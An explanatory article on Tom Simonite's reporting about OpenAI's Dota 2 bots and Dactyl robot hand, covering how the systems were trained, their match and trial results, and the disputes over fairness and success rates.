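# Tom Simonite's coverage of OpenAI's Dota 2 bots and robotics demonstrations

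## What Simonite published, and what is on record about it

Tom Simonite is an English technology journalist who reported on artificial intelligence for the American magazine WIRED from 2017 to 2022. Early in that period, OpenAI, now known for ChatGPT, was a research laboratory with little to sell, and it showed its work through public demonstrations. Its bots played the video game Dota 2 against professionals in 2018 and 2019. In the same years, its robot hand, Dactyl, learned to turn a cube in its fingers and then to solve a Rubik's Cube. OpenAI trained the bots and the hand with the same learning code, according to its paper *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019). Simonite's byline is on record for two articles about the bots but none about the hand.

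### From New Scientist to The Washington Post

Simonite studied natural sciences at Cambridge and science communication at Imperial College London, then spent five years writing and editing technology news at New Scientist. By 2013 he was a senior editor at MIT Technology Review in San Francisco, covering hardware and software, according to EmTech MIT's conference profile, *Tom Simonite*. He later became the magazine's San Francisco bureau chief. His MIT Technology Review author page, *Tom Simonite*, lists ten stories from May and June 2017, his last two months there. Four have AI in the title, including one on how the field could keep accelerating after Moore's law (the long run of steady gains in chip density). The rest include stories on quantum computing, blockchains and the internet's effect on democracy.

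At WIRED, AI became Simonite's whole beat. Roush (2022), in *Simonite moves to editing role at Wired*, reports that he joined in June 2017 and moved from senior writer to editor of business stories in July 2022. By those dates he reported on AI for the magazine for about five years, though an older Pulitzer Center profile gives six. Either way, the Dota 2 articles came early, about a year after he joined.

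The Washington Post hired Simonite as tech companies editor in June 2024, as Roush (2024) reported in *Washington Post hires Simonite as tech companies editor*. Whether he still has the job is uncertain. The Post laid off a third of its staff on February 4, 2026, Bauder (2026) reported for the Associated Press. The technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler lost his job in the cuts, and he wrote in *The truth about covering tech at Bezos’s Washington Post* that most of the paper's tech reporters did too. Simonite was an editor, so Fowler's remark doesn't settle his case. *Tom Simonite*, a Pulitzer Center profile newer than the one that places him at WIRED, says he edits technology coverage for the Post from San Francisco, but it is undated.

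### OpenAI and Dota 2 in 2018

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated goal was to develop artificial general intelligence, software that can do most of the intellectual work people do, for everyone's benefit. In 2018 it published papers and released code for other researchers, and had no product that the general public would recognise. Musk left the board that February, but journalists kept linking his name to the bots, and it appears in the headline of one of Simonite's two articles.

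Dota 2 is a competitive game from the American company Valve. Two teams of five play on a large map, and each player controls one character, a "hero", with its own abilities. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base, which it can reach only by breaking through defensive towers. A match takes about 45 minutes. Unlike chess players, who see the whole board, Dota 2 players see only the area near their own side and have to guess what the enemy is doing elsewhere. OpenAI picked the game partly for this reason, hoping that software able to cope with its uncertainty would be closer to coping with the real world. OpenAI was also drawn to the game because it ran on Linux, had a big audience on the streaming site Twitch, and came with a programming interface through which a bot could read the state of play directly. The game's annual world championship, The International,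 gave OpenAI a place to show its bots.

### How a bot learns without a teacher

OpenAI trained the bots by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error aimed at maximising a numerical reward. Nobody gives the software good moves to copy. At each step it takes in the state of the game, picks an action, and receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. A training algorithm then goes over many such steps and adjusts the software so that actions that led to better results than expected become more likely, and those that led to worse results become less likely. This produces a "policy", a rule that gives every available action a probability based on what the software can observe at that moment. Training is a search for the policy that earns the highest total reward on average. MIT Technology Review's *A robot hand taught itself to solve a Rubik’s Cube* compares the technique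 to the way animals learn.

Rewarding a Dota 2 bot only for winning makes learning hard, because a win comes once, at the end of a long match, and thousands of earlier actions may have contributed to it. OpenAI therefore also rewarded smaller successes along the way, such as killing an enemy or destroying a tower. These rewards give the software something to learn from within minutes, but they also build in some human opinion about what good play looks like.

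A bot also needs an opponent, so OpenAI used self-play, in which the system trains against current and past copies of itself. Both sides play badly at first, so even a crude tactic can win a game. The opponent improves along with the bot, which keeps games roughly even at every skill level without human players or recordings of their games. OpenAI included past copies because a system that plays only against its latest version can forget how to beat strategies it has stopped using.

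### The two articles on the bots

The evidence for Simonite's coverage comes from the reference notes to an online encyclopedia's entry on OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team of five bots. The notes list two WIRED pieces under his name. "Can Bots Outwit Humans in One of the Biggest Esports Games?" is dated June 25, 2018. "Pro Gamers Fend off Elon Musk-Backed AI Bots—for Now" has no publication date in the notes, but it was out by August 24, 2018, when the Internet Archive saved a copy.

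Simonite's June 25 article appeared the same day that OpenAI announced the team on its own blog and Jeremy Kahn of Bloomberg and James Vincent of The Verge published their stories. When several stories appear together like this, the company has usually briefed reporters in advance and agreed a release time with them. Nothing on record confirms that OpenAI did so, but Simonite's article looks like part of the launch coverage rather than a story he found on his own.

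The encyclopedia's editors cite the June article twice. They cite it with Bloomberg and CNBC for how the bots learned, which was by playing themselves repeatedly and collecting rewards for kills and destroyed towers. They also cite it, with OpenAI's blog and two stories from The Verge, for the statement that by June 2018 the bots could play as a full team and beat amateur and semi-professional sides. They cite the August article once, with Matthew Hutson on Medium and Katyanna Quach in The Register, for the two games the bots played at The International 2018. The bots lost both, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and the other to a group of former Chinese professionals.

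When several articles are cited together for a claim, the citation is weak evidence of what any one of them reported. For instance, according to the entry, the bots played themselves "hundreds of times a day", a claim for which it cites Simonite, Bloomberg and CNBC together. OpenAI's own figure was about 180 years of play per day, or roughly 1.6 million hours. At 45 minutes a match, that is about two million matches a day, so "hundreds" is too low by a factor of thousands. The error could equally have come from Simonite, one of the other two outlets, or a volunteer editor paraphrasing in a hurry, and the notes don't show which.

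This account of the two articles relies on those citations, not on WIRED's text. The citations show that the articles exist, who wrote them and roughly what events they cover, but not how Simonite weighed the bots' progress against their limits, which is what a reader would most want to know about the coverage. In 2018 the bots played a simplified version of the game and needed an enormous amount of computing power to learn it, but the citations don't show whether Simonite mentioned these facts or how prominently. They also don't show which outside experts he quoted, if any, or how he interpreted the August defeats. The headline's "for Now" is weak evidence that he expected the bots to win eventually, because editors write the headlines at most magazines.

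The list may also be incomplete. OpenAI first showed a Dota 2 bot in August 2017, in a one-on-one match, when Simonite had been at WIRED for about two months. In April 2019 the five-bot team beat the reigning world champions. The encyclopedia's editors cite other outlets for both events, but they were citing the articles they had available, so this is very little evidence about whether Simonite covered either one.

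### The robot hand

No available source names Simonite as the author of a story about the robot hand, either when OpenAI first showed it in 2018 or when it returned with the Rubik's Cube in October 2019. He was WIRED's AI writer, and the hand ran on the bots' learning code, but another WIRED reporter could have covered it. Unless a byline turns up, WIRED's coverage of the hand should not be quoted as his. The MIT Technology Review article on the Rubik's Cube isn't evidence that he covered the hand either, because it came out more than two years after he had left that magazine.

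### Simonite on covering AI, and his employer on Simonite

Outside his articles, the most direct record of Simonite discussing his own work is a podcast interview, *A 5-Minute Explanation* (Rajpurkar, Saporta and colleagues, 2021), which is dated November 29, 2021 and runs almost 34 minutes. According to The AI Health Podcast's summary, they discussed his writing process and the difficulty of keeping the public informed about AI and health. The summary doesn't include his answers. Even a full transcript might contain little about the Dota 2 articles, because the podcast covers health and the articles were more than three years old by then.

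His part in training other journalists is better documented. He co-designed the AI Spotlight Series, a set of free courses from the Pulitzer Center, an American nonprofit that supports journalism. Nieman Lab (2024) reported that the series began in April 2024 and aimed to teach 1,000 journalists over two years to do what the organisers call AI accountability reporting. About 40 people came to the first session, at the University of California, Berkeley, which covered basic AI concepts for reporters who don't normally write about technology. Karen Hao, the lead designer, told Nieman Lab that journalists who understood the fundamentals would start finding stories by themselves. The Pulitzer Center (2025) lists Simonite among the editors it brought in, along with Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of WIRED. Nearly 3,000 reporters and editors had taken part, in seven languages, by the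 time the Pulitzer Center released the curriculum to the public as 14 modules in three tracks.

Simonite helps to teach accountability reporting, but that doesn't show he was critical of OpenAI's demonstrations in 2018. Hao led the design of the curriculum, several people contributed to it, and the stated rationale is hers. The project also started almost six years after the Dota 2 articles, when the technology and the companies behind it had changed a great deal, and many journalists' views of them had changed too.

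The only published assessment of his reporting found so far is the Post's hiring memo of June 2024, signed by four of the paper's editors and printed by Talking Biz News. The editors praise his "impactful stories" as a reporter, though a memo announcing a new colleague is unlikely to include criticism. They cite one story about the disturbing turn a community of gamers took with text-writing software and another about how Google forced out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. They also credit him, as an editor at WIRED, with helping reporters break the news that OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy chips from a company backed by Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Both of the AI stories the editors chose from his years as a reporter are about harm or conflict, and the memo doesn't mention the Dota 2 bots or the robot hand.

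## How the Dota 2 bots worked and what their matches showed

OpenAI kept changing OpenAI Five for ten months and published two main accounts of it. A blog post (OpenAI, 2018) described an early version on June 25, the day Simonite's first article on the bots appeared. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) described the version that had beaten the world champions. The method was nearly the same in both versions, but many of the numbers were different.

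### From game data to an action

OpenAI Five took in about 20,000 numbers from the game's programming interface rather than watching a screen as a human player does. The numbers gave details such as the position and health of each visible unit and the time left before a spell was ready again. They left out enemies hidden from human players, but also some things that humans could see. Until shortly before the June post, for example, they didn't include the zones where one hero's shrapnel falls. The bots learned to walk out of these zones, because their health was falling, but they didn't learn to avoid walking in.

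Each hero had its own LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The memory matters because the game hides most of the map, and an enemy who was visible ten seconds ago is probably still nearby. The June networks had 1,024 memory units each, and the final ones had 4,096. In the final version, all five heroes ran copies of one network with 159 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The copies received nearly identical data, plus a signal for which hero to control, and each kept its own memory.

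Every fourth frame, or 7.5 times a second, each network assigned probabilities to the available actions and picked one at random according to them. An action combined a basic choice, such as attacking or casting a spell, with details such as the target. OpenAI counted 170,000 possible actions per hero, of which about 1,000 were valid at a typical moment, compared with about 35 valid moves in chess and 250 in Go. Berner and colleagues, whose count includes target positions, found averages of 8,000 to 80,000, depending on the hero. Each network made about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute match.

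Scripts written by OpenAI's staff, rather than the networks, chose which items a hero bought, in what order it improved its abilities, and how its courier moved. The courier is a unit that carries purchases from the shop. The bots still used these scripts when they played the world champions. OpenAI said that the bots learned "entirely from self-play", which is fair for moving and fighting but not for choosing items, which is a large part of skill at Dota 2.

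### Rewards and team spirit

The bots' reward was based on statistics that human players also watch. In the final version, winning added 5 points, destroying an outer tower 2.25 and each unit of gold 0.006, while dying subtracted 1. Killing an enemy hero subtracted 0.6 points, because the gold and experience from a kill already earned a large reward and OpenAI wanted to reduce the total. Staff chose the weights at the start from their knowledge of the game and adjusted them only slightly afterwards. The training code also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, so that the two teams couldn't both gain from behavior such as leaving each other alone to collect gold.

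A weight called "team spirit" (τ) set how much the heroes shared their rewards. If ρ is a hero's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero received (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. If one hero earns 10 points and its four teammates earn nothing, the average is 2. At τ = 0 the hero keeps all 10. At τ = 0.5 it receives 6 and each teammate receives 1, and at τ = 1 everyone receives 2. OpenAI started with a low τ, which gave each hero a clear signal about its own fighting, and raised it to 1 as training went on.

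OpenAI also tested how much the bots depended on these detailed rewards. A one-on-one bot that earned points only for winning took about ten times as long to train and levelled off at around semi-professional strength. In a small five-on-five run with the same restriction, the bots learned to beat OpenAI's hand-written bot consistently, though the hand-written bot could beat only beginners.

### Training with PPO

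OpenAI trained the networks with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. A second output of the network estimates how much reward is still to come, and PPO compares what followed an action with that estimate to determine whether the result was better or worse than expected. Because a single lucky fight could push the policy too far, PPO also limits the gain from changing an action's probability in each round of updates. OpenAI set the limit at 20%, so making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before brought no further gain in that round.

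In June 2018 the training used 128,000 processor cores to run the games and 256 graphics chips (GPUs) for the learning. By the end OpenAI was using up to 1,536 GPUs for the learning alone. The bots played 80% of their games against their current selves and 20% against past versions. At first the heroes wandered aimlessly, but after several days they were stealing resources from opponents and moving around the map to help each other.

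An earlier one-on-one bot, trained only through self-play, beat other bots in March 2017 but "got confused against humans", whose play was unlike anything in its training. OpenAI then randomly varied the heroes' health, speed and starting level during training, and the bot began to beat people. The robotics team used a similar technique for the robot hand.

### How far ahead the training reached

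Training multiplies a reward that is k decisions away by γ^k, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. During the June 2018 run, OpenAI gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997. At 7.5 decisions a second, this small difference compounds quickly.

With a discount factor of γ, a reward loses half its weight after ln(0.5)/ln(γ) decisions. That is about 346 decisions, or 46 seconds, when γ is 0.998, and about 2,310 decisions, or just over five minutes, when γ is 0.9997. A reward 20 minutes away is 9,000 decisions away. It keeps about 7% of its full value when γ is 0.9997 (0.9997^9,000 ≈ 0.07), but only about one part in 67 million when γ is 0.998.

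This shows which rewards the training took into account, but not that the bots planned. Unlike chess programs, OpenAI Five did not search through possible futures before choosing an action. It chose each action directly from the current data and its memory, so what looks like a plan could be a habit that training had strengthened because it tended to bring rewards minutes later. The detailed rewards make this harder to judge. With γ at 0.9997, a win 20 minutes away adds about 0.34 points to the value of an action, while destroying an outer tower early in a match adds about 2.25 immediately. A bot could therefore attack towers all game with the final win having little influence on its actions.

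Berner and colleagues have better evidence about how far ahead the bots planned than the discount factor. They continued training a skilled bot with different time horizons. Bots with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, though the gains shrank. They also trained small add-on networks to predict, from a hero's memory, whether the hero would soon help destroy a particular building. In the first game against the world champions, these predictions rose as heroes attacked a tower and fell when defenders chased them away. The memory therefore held some information about what a hero was about to do, at least over a couple of minutes, which is well short of a strategy for a whole match. After the final public games in April 2019, OpenAI still planned to study how far the bots relied on snap judgments.

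### One against one, 2017

At The International in August 2017, OpenAI's one-on-one bot beat Danil "Dendi" Ishutin, a former world champion, 2–0 on stage. In the days before, it had beaten the top player Arteezy 10–0 and SumaiL, the leading one-on-one player, 6–0. OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) stressed that the bot played "under standard tournament rules". But one-on-one is a much smaller game than five-on-five, and the bot could play only one hero, Shadow Fiend. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk heralds the future of AI as a Dota 2 bot* pointed out that this hero depends on exact timing and placement, which suit a machine.

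Unfamiliar tactics could also beat the bot. The professional player Pajkatt won a game by buying an item early that the bot had never faced, and OpenAI added that purchase to the training. Visitors to the tournament then played the bot more than 1,000 times. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), they found three kinds of trick that worked. In one, the player led a growing crowd of the bot's computer-controlled soldiers around the map until the bot's tower fell. In *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, Irpan (2017) called the demonstration awesome but said only "maybe" on whether it advanced machine learning.

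### Five against five, 2018

The table gives the major five-on-five matches that Berner and colleagues list. Four of the eight were private.

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 6, 2018 | OpenAI staff and audience teams | 4–0 | Same five heroes on both sides, several couriers |
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | 18 heroes, several couriers |
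| August 9, 2018 (private) | Team Secret | 1–2 | 18 heroes, several couriers |
| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming, then Chinese stars | 0–2 | Preset heroes, one courier |
| October 5, 2018 (private) | Team Lithium | 3–0 | One courier |
| January 16, 2019 (private) | SG Esports | 4–0 | One courier |
| February 1, 2019 (private) | Alliance | 3–0 | One courier |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 2–0 | 17 heroes, one courier |

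OpenAI Five also won two of its first three games against an amateur team at the 93rd percentile of players, and two of its first three against a semi-professional team at the 99th. OpenAI had expected to lose badly to both. William "Blitz" Lee, a professional commentator who watched the June tests and played in one, compared the bots to "five selfless players". He rated them only about average at last-hitting, the basic skill of landing the killing blow to earn gold, so their strength was coordination.

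The June rules, however, fixed the heroes and banned invisibility, wards (items that reveal part of the map) and fights with Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. Inverse objected that OpenAI had "dumbed down the rules". OpenAI described wards and Roshan as central to professional play, and it added both before the August 5 match. It also slowed the bots' reactions from 80 to 200 milliseconds.

On August 5 the bots won the first two games in under 25 minutes each. OpenAI (2018) reported the next day that they had also chosen their own heroes. The network estimated its chance of winning, and OpenAI computed this estimate for all 11 million possible match-ups. After hero selection for game one, the estimate was 95%, though human observers thought the teams were about even. For game three the audience deliberately chose bad heroes for the bots. The estimate fell to 2.9%, and the bots lost. The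 estimates were learned in self-play and might not have held against people, but they favored the winner in all three games. Hero selection could therefore come close to deciding a match, and OpenAI's program had an estimate for every match-up, while the humans had to rely on their experience of a much larger game.

Four days later Team Secret, a professional team, won two of three private games against the bots. The bots' losses at The International, the subject of Simonite's second article, shouldn't have been much of a surprise. The Register (2018) described the event as a best-of-three with a different human team each day. PaiN Gaming won in a little over 50 minutes, and the Chinese players won the next day in about 45. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the bots had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

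The courier rule changed just before The International. Until then, each hero had its own courier, which could not be killed and brought a constant supply of healing items, so the bots could attack without going home to recover. At the tournament, each team had one courier, which could be killed, and the bots had trained with it for only six days. OpenAI denied that the courier had caused the losses and blamed too little training, bugs and the remaining scripts. The bots then won all ten games in private matches under the same rule, which supports OpenAI's claim about the courier.

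Berner and colleagues add that the team had doubted before the tournament whether the bots could match the best humans. In the last few days, staff took the risk of adjusting the learning rate, the size of each training step, by hand, which they later decided was a bad method. Berner and colleagues also write that early versions of the bots preferred large fights to gathering resources. This won some games in under 20 minutes, but when the bots fell behind, they couldn't recover and often lost after more than 45 minutes. Both August defeats fit this pattern. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* noted that gold mattered more than kills in these games, and that the human teams trapped the bots in situations they couldn't escape.

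### OG and the public games

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in games of 38 and 21 minutes. OpenAI (2019) attributed the turnaround since the previous August to eight times as much training compute, about 800 petaflop/s-days in total. One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI also reported that the new version beat the 2018 version 99.9% of the time, though on an updated game that the 2018 version had never trained on.

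More compute can't fully explain the improvement. Three days after the second defeat, OpenAI enlarged the network from about 44 million parameters to 157 million, and it later gave the bots more data and more actions. After the OG match, Berner and colleagues used the finished design to train a new bot, Rerun, from scratch. Rerun used 150 petaflop/s-days of compute and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. If OpenAI's factor of eight is right, the 2018 bots had used about 100 petaflop/s-days when they lost, so a better design and about 50% more compute were enough to produce a stronger bot than the one that beat OG.

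The match against OG still used a restricted version of the game. Players could choose from 17 heroes instead of 117, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units. Seventeen heroes allow 4.9 million match-ups, few enough for OpenAI's program to evaluate every one, while 117 would allow about 22 quadrillion. OpenAI had tried to widen the pool to 25, but the bots' play with the added heroes reached only about the 95th percentile of players in the time available. In a small experiment, training with 80 heroes was just 20% slower, but the experiment covered only the early stages, so the failed attempt at 25 is better evidence about professional play.

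From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against the bots or alongside them. Berner and colleagues record 7,257 competitive games, of which the bots won 7,215 and lost 42, to 29 different teams. The 99.4% win rate in the headlines covers only these games. GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a total of 42,729 games, which includes cooperative games, in which people and bots shared a team. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reproduced OpenAI's count of 35,466 cooperative games. Adding the 7,257 competitive games gives 42,723, six fewer than GamesBeat's total.

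The 7,215 wins include 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them right after choosing heroes. Without these, the bots won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%, so the abandoned games make little difference to the win rate.

OpenAI wanted to know whether the public could find a reliable way to beat the bots, as visitors had in 2017. Greg Brockman, its chief technology officer, said afterwards that nobody had found an easy one. But ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reported that one team won ten games in a row by split-pushing, or attacking in several places at once. According to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, the bots couldn't adapt because OpenAI had switched off their learning for the event. A strategy that wins ten games in a row is an exploit, but it must have been hard to carry out, since very few other teams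 won even three in a row.

### The fairness dispute

In June 2018 Bill Gates called the bots' wins a big deal because they had "required teamwork and collaboration". AI researchers told MIT Technology Review that Dota 2 was so complicated that beating even amateurs was an achievement. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, predicted after the bots' defeats in August that they would "get there, and sooner than expected". The bots beat OG less than eight months later, although with the smaller set of heroes.

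Matthew Gault of Motherboard, Vice's technology site, was much less impressed by the August 5 win, which the headline of his article called "basically cheating". According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Beating Humans At 'Dota 2' Because It's Basically Cheating*, Gault argued that the bots relied on "significant guardrails and an inhuman advantage". The guardrails included the small pool of heroes, and the advantage was direct access to the game's data.

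OpenAI had answered much of this before the article came out. It had published the restrictions in advance and was removing them one by one. It argued that the bots received only data a human player was allowed to know, and that making them read the screen would take thousands more GPUs. Brockman told The Register (*What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018) that keeping track of the map was a basic skill for humans anyway. The same article noted that the bots could calculate the exact range of their attacks, which people can't.

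Reaction time is the easier part of the dispute to settle. Brockman calculated that the June bots observed an event 1.5 frames late on average and could act one frame after that. At 33 milliseconds per frame, their reaction time was 82.5 milliseconds. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see. OpenAI slowed the bots to 200 milliseconds and saw no evidence that their play changed, and the final version averaged 217 milliseconds. Fast reactions may have helped in the June tests, but they can't explain the win over OG.

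The data advantage is harder to dismiss. The change log that Berner and colleagues published includes the entry "remove 'cheating' observations" for August 18, 2018, the day after Slashdot picked up Gault's article. They don't explain what these observations were or whether they had helped on August 5. Even afterward, the bots received everything their team could legally know 7.5 times a second, while a human has to click on heroes one at a time to check what they are carrying. Berner and colleagues acknowledge the difference and say they don't believe it biased the comparison much, but they report no experiment that measured it, so the size of its effect is unknown. OpenAI disclosed the advantage, so "cheating" is too strong a word for it, but OpenAI Five kept it through its last match.

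## How the robot hand learned, and what critics disputed

OpenAI Five could read the state of its game directly, but a physical robot has to estimate the state of the world from late and noisy sensor readings. It would also wear out if it practised for centuries. OpenAI therefore trained Dactyl in simulation and moved the finished software to a real hand with no further training. It announced the first results on July 30, 2018, five weeks after introducing the Dota 2 team.

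### Turning a block

Dactyl controlled a Shadow Dexterous Hand, a human-like hand from the British company Shadow Robot. The hand has 24 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), compared with 7 for a typical robot arm. It had been on sale since 2005, but *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues, 2018) noted that few people used it because it was so hard to control.

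OpenAI's researchers placed a block on the palm and gave Dactyl a target orientation. Once the block was within about 23 degrees of the target, Dactyl received a new target. A trial ended when the hand dropped the block, spent 80 seconds on one target, or reached 50 targets in a row.

The system used two neural networks. A vision network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. About 12 times a second, a control network used this estimate and the positions of the fingertips, which a motion-capture system tracked, to choose how far to move each joint. Like the Dota 2 bots, the control network was an LSTM that learned through PPO. At each step, its reward was how much the angle between the block and the target had shrunk. Reaching a target added 5 points, and dropping the block subtracted 20.

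The hand had touch sensors in its fingertips, but OpenAI didn't use them. Their readings changed with air pressure and temperature, which made them hard to simulate.

### From the simulation to the real hand

The simulation was only a rough copy of the hand. The simulated fingertips were rigid, while the real ones were rubber, and the simulated motors turned the joints directly instead of pulling on tendons. A network trained in a single simulation can learn to rely on such errors and then fail on the real robot. To address this, OpenAI used domain randomization, which varies the simulation so widely that the real world is likely to resemble one more variation.

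For each attempt, the training program picked new physical properties at random. It multiplied masses by a number between 0.5 and 1.5, friction by one between 0.7 and 1.3, and the block's size by one between 0.95 and 1.05. It also slightly changed the strength and direction of gravity, delayed the hand's movements and applied small random forces to the block. The vision network learned from computer-generated images with random lighting, surface textures and camera positions.

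The control network had no direct measurements of friction or weight, but its memory let it infer them from how the block had moved so far. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that five seconds into a simulated attempt, they could use this memory to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. On the real hand, control networks without memory achieved a median of at most 3.5 rotations in a row, compared with 13 for the full system. The median was zero when training included no randomization.

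The network needed about 3 years of simulated experience to learn to turn the block in an unvaried simulation, but about 100 years when OpenAI randomized the physical conditions. According to OpenAI's *Learning dexterity* (2018), the 100 years took 50 hours on 6,144 processor cores and 8 GPUs. The Dota 2 bots were using about 20 times as many cores and 32 times as many GPUs in June 2018.

Nakashima (2018) reported for the Associated Press, in *A robotic hand can juggle a cube*, that OpenAI paid Google $3,500 for the computing. That figure excludes the cost of the hand, the tracking equipment and about a year of work by the research team.

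The table shows how many rotations in a row the real hand achieved, with ten trials per row.

| Object and tracking method | Median | Mean | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block, motion capture | 13 | 18.8 | 50 | 1 |
| Block, cameras | 11.5 | 15.2 | 46 | 1 |
| Block, motion capture, one wrist joint locked | 28.5 | 26.4 | 50 | 9 |
| Eight-sided prism, motion capture | 5 | 7.8 | 27 | 1 |

In simulation, the median for the block with exact tracking was 50, the maximum, so randomization had narrowed the gap between simulation and reality but not closed it. The hand also broke often. Because repairs sometimes changed how it behaved and OpenAI ran the tests at different times, the results are harder to compare.

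MIT Technology Review's *An AI-driven robot hand spent a hundred years teaching itself* (2018) misreported the main result as success "just 13 out of 50 times". Thirteen was the median number of successful rotations in a row, and OpenAI stopped a trial if it reached 50. The ten trials in the table's top row add up to 188 successful rotations and nine failures, a success rate of about 95% per rotation.

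The same article quoted Rodney Brooks, a robotics pioneer and emeritus professor at MIT, who didn't expect the hand to be used in industry soon but thought the research worth doing. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nakashima that the important point was how much progress was possible in simulation. The real hand also let OpenAI check its own methods. Its spokesman Jack Clark told Axios in *A robot hand is a breakthrough for more capable AI* (2018) that it was hard to judge progress made only in simulators.

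### What the Rubik's Cube version added

OpenAI began trying to solve a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand in May 2017. It solved one in simulation that July but did not do it with the physical hand until October 2019.

The moves that solved the puzzle came from Kociemba's algorithm, a standard method for finding short solutions, not from anything the hand had learned. OpenAI's program then broke them into 90-degree turns of the top face and flips of the whole cube to bring another face to the top. The control network learned to carry out these steps without dropping the cube.

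In 2018 OpenAI's staff had set the ranges for domain randomization by hand and adjusted them after tests on the robot. For the Rubik's Cube they automated this, with a method they called automatic domain randomization (ADR). It works as follows:

1. Training starts in a single simulation based on measurements of the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. The program picks one property, such as friction, and sets it to the top or bottom of its current range. It chooses the other properties at random from theirs.
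3. It measures how well the network does and averages the results over many attempts.
4. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves that end of the range outward. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves that end inward.

The network therefore meets harder conditions only once it can handle easier ones. OpenAI measured how varied the conditions were by their entropy, the average of ln(high − low) over all the properties, where "high" and "low" are the ends of each property's range. In the Rubik's Cube experiments, the entropy was at most −0.569 for the hand-picked ranges and 0.479 for the best ADR network. That difference of 1.048 means the ADR ranges were typically almost three times as wide (e^1.048 ≈ 2.85). By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, compared with 9.8 on Earth.

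OpenAI also compared ADR with manually chosen ranges on the 2018 block task. With equal training time and computing power, the ADR network averaged 13.3 rotations in a row on the real hand, compared with 2.7 for the network trained on manually chosen ranges. But OpenAI had changed the hand and the simulation since 2018 without adjusting those ranges to match. Even the original 2018 network averaged only 4.0 on the new setup, down from 18.8. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ADR saves staff from readjusting the ranges, but weaker evidence that it outperforms well-tuned ranges. Another ADR network, which OpenAI trained for longer and with more computing power, averaged 32.0.

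Training for the Rubik's Cube took several months on 64 GPUs and 29,440 processor cores. It added up to about 13,000 years of simulated experience, compared with about 40,000 for OpenAI Five.

### Two successes in ten

To turn the faces, the control network needed the angle of each one. The fingers often hid the faces from the cameras, so OpenAI rebuilt the electronics of a Giiker cube, a commercial Rubik's Cube with built-in sensors, to measure the angles to within about 5 degrees and send them by Bluetooth. The cameras still supplied the position and orientation of the whole cube. OpenAI also tested a camera-only version, using a cube without electronics. The cube's only modification was a corner cut from each center sticker, so that the vision network could detect which way the face had turned.

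For the measured tests, OpenAI started with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is physically as hard as solving it. Every trial used the same sequence of 43 steps (26 turns and 17 flips), and OpenAI counted 22 steps as half.

| Training | Source of face angles | Reached half | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked ranges, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
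| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, months (best network) | Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, months (best network) | Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

In its announcement, OpenAI reported that its best network had a success rate of 60% for scrambles that take 15 turns to undo and 20% for a "maximally difficult" scramble that takes 26. Both figures come from the same ten trials of one sequence, in which the hand got at least halfway six times and finished twice. Ten trials are too few for a precise rate, and the 95% confidence intervals run from about 26% to 88% for getting halfway and from 3% to 56% for finishing.

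In one respect the test was harder than everyday use. Any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in 26 quarter turns or fewer, and only about three of the 43 quintillion positions need all 26. OpenAI took its sequence from the official program that generates random competition scrambles, so the resulting position could almost certainly be solved in fewer than 26 turns. With fewer steps to carry out, the hand should solve a typical scramble more than 20% of the time.

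The individual steps were also more reliable than the low overall rate suggests. If every step were equally likely to succeed, finishing 43 of them 20% of the time would require a success rate of about 96% per step (0.963^43 ≈ 0.2). In practice the hand failed more often early in a trial, which OpenAI attributed to the network still adapting to the cube. Simulated tests support this explanation. Over 10,000 trials, the average time for a flip fell by about 1.6 seconds, to about 4 seconds, as the trial went on, and rose again when the researchers wiped the network's memory.

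The researchers also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied fingers together, covered it with a blanket and poked the cube with a toy giraffe. The hand could still perform several turns and flips each time, but OpenAI didn't measure how often it failed.

### The dispute over "solving"

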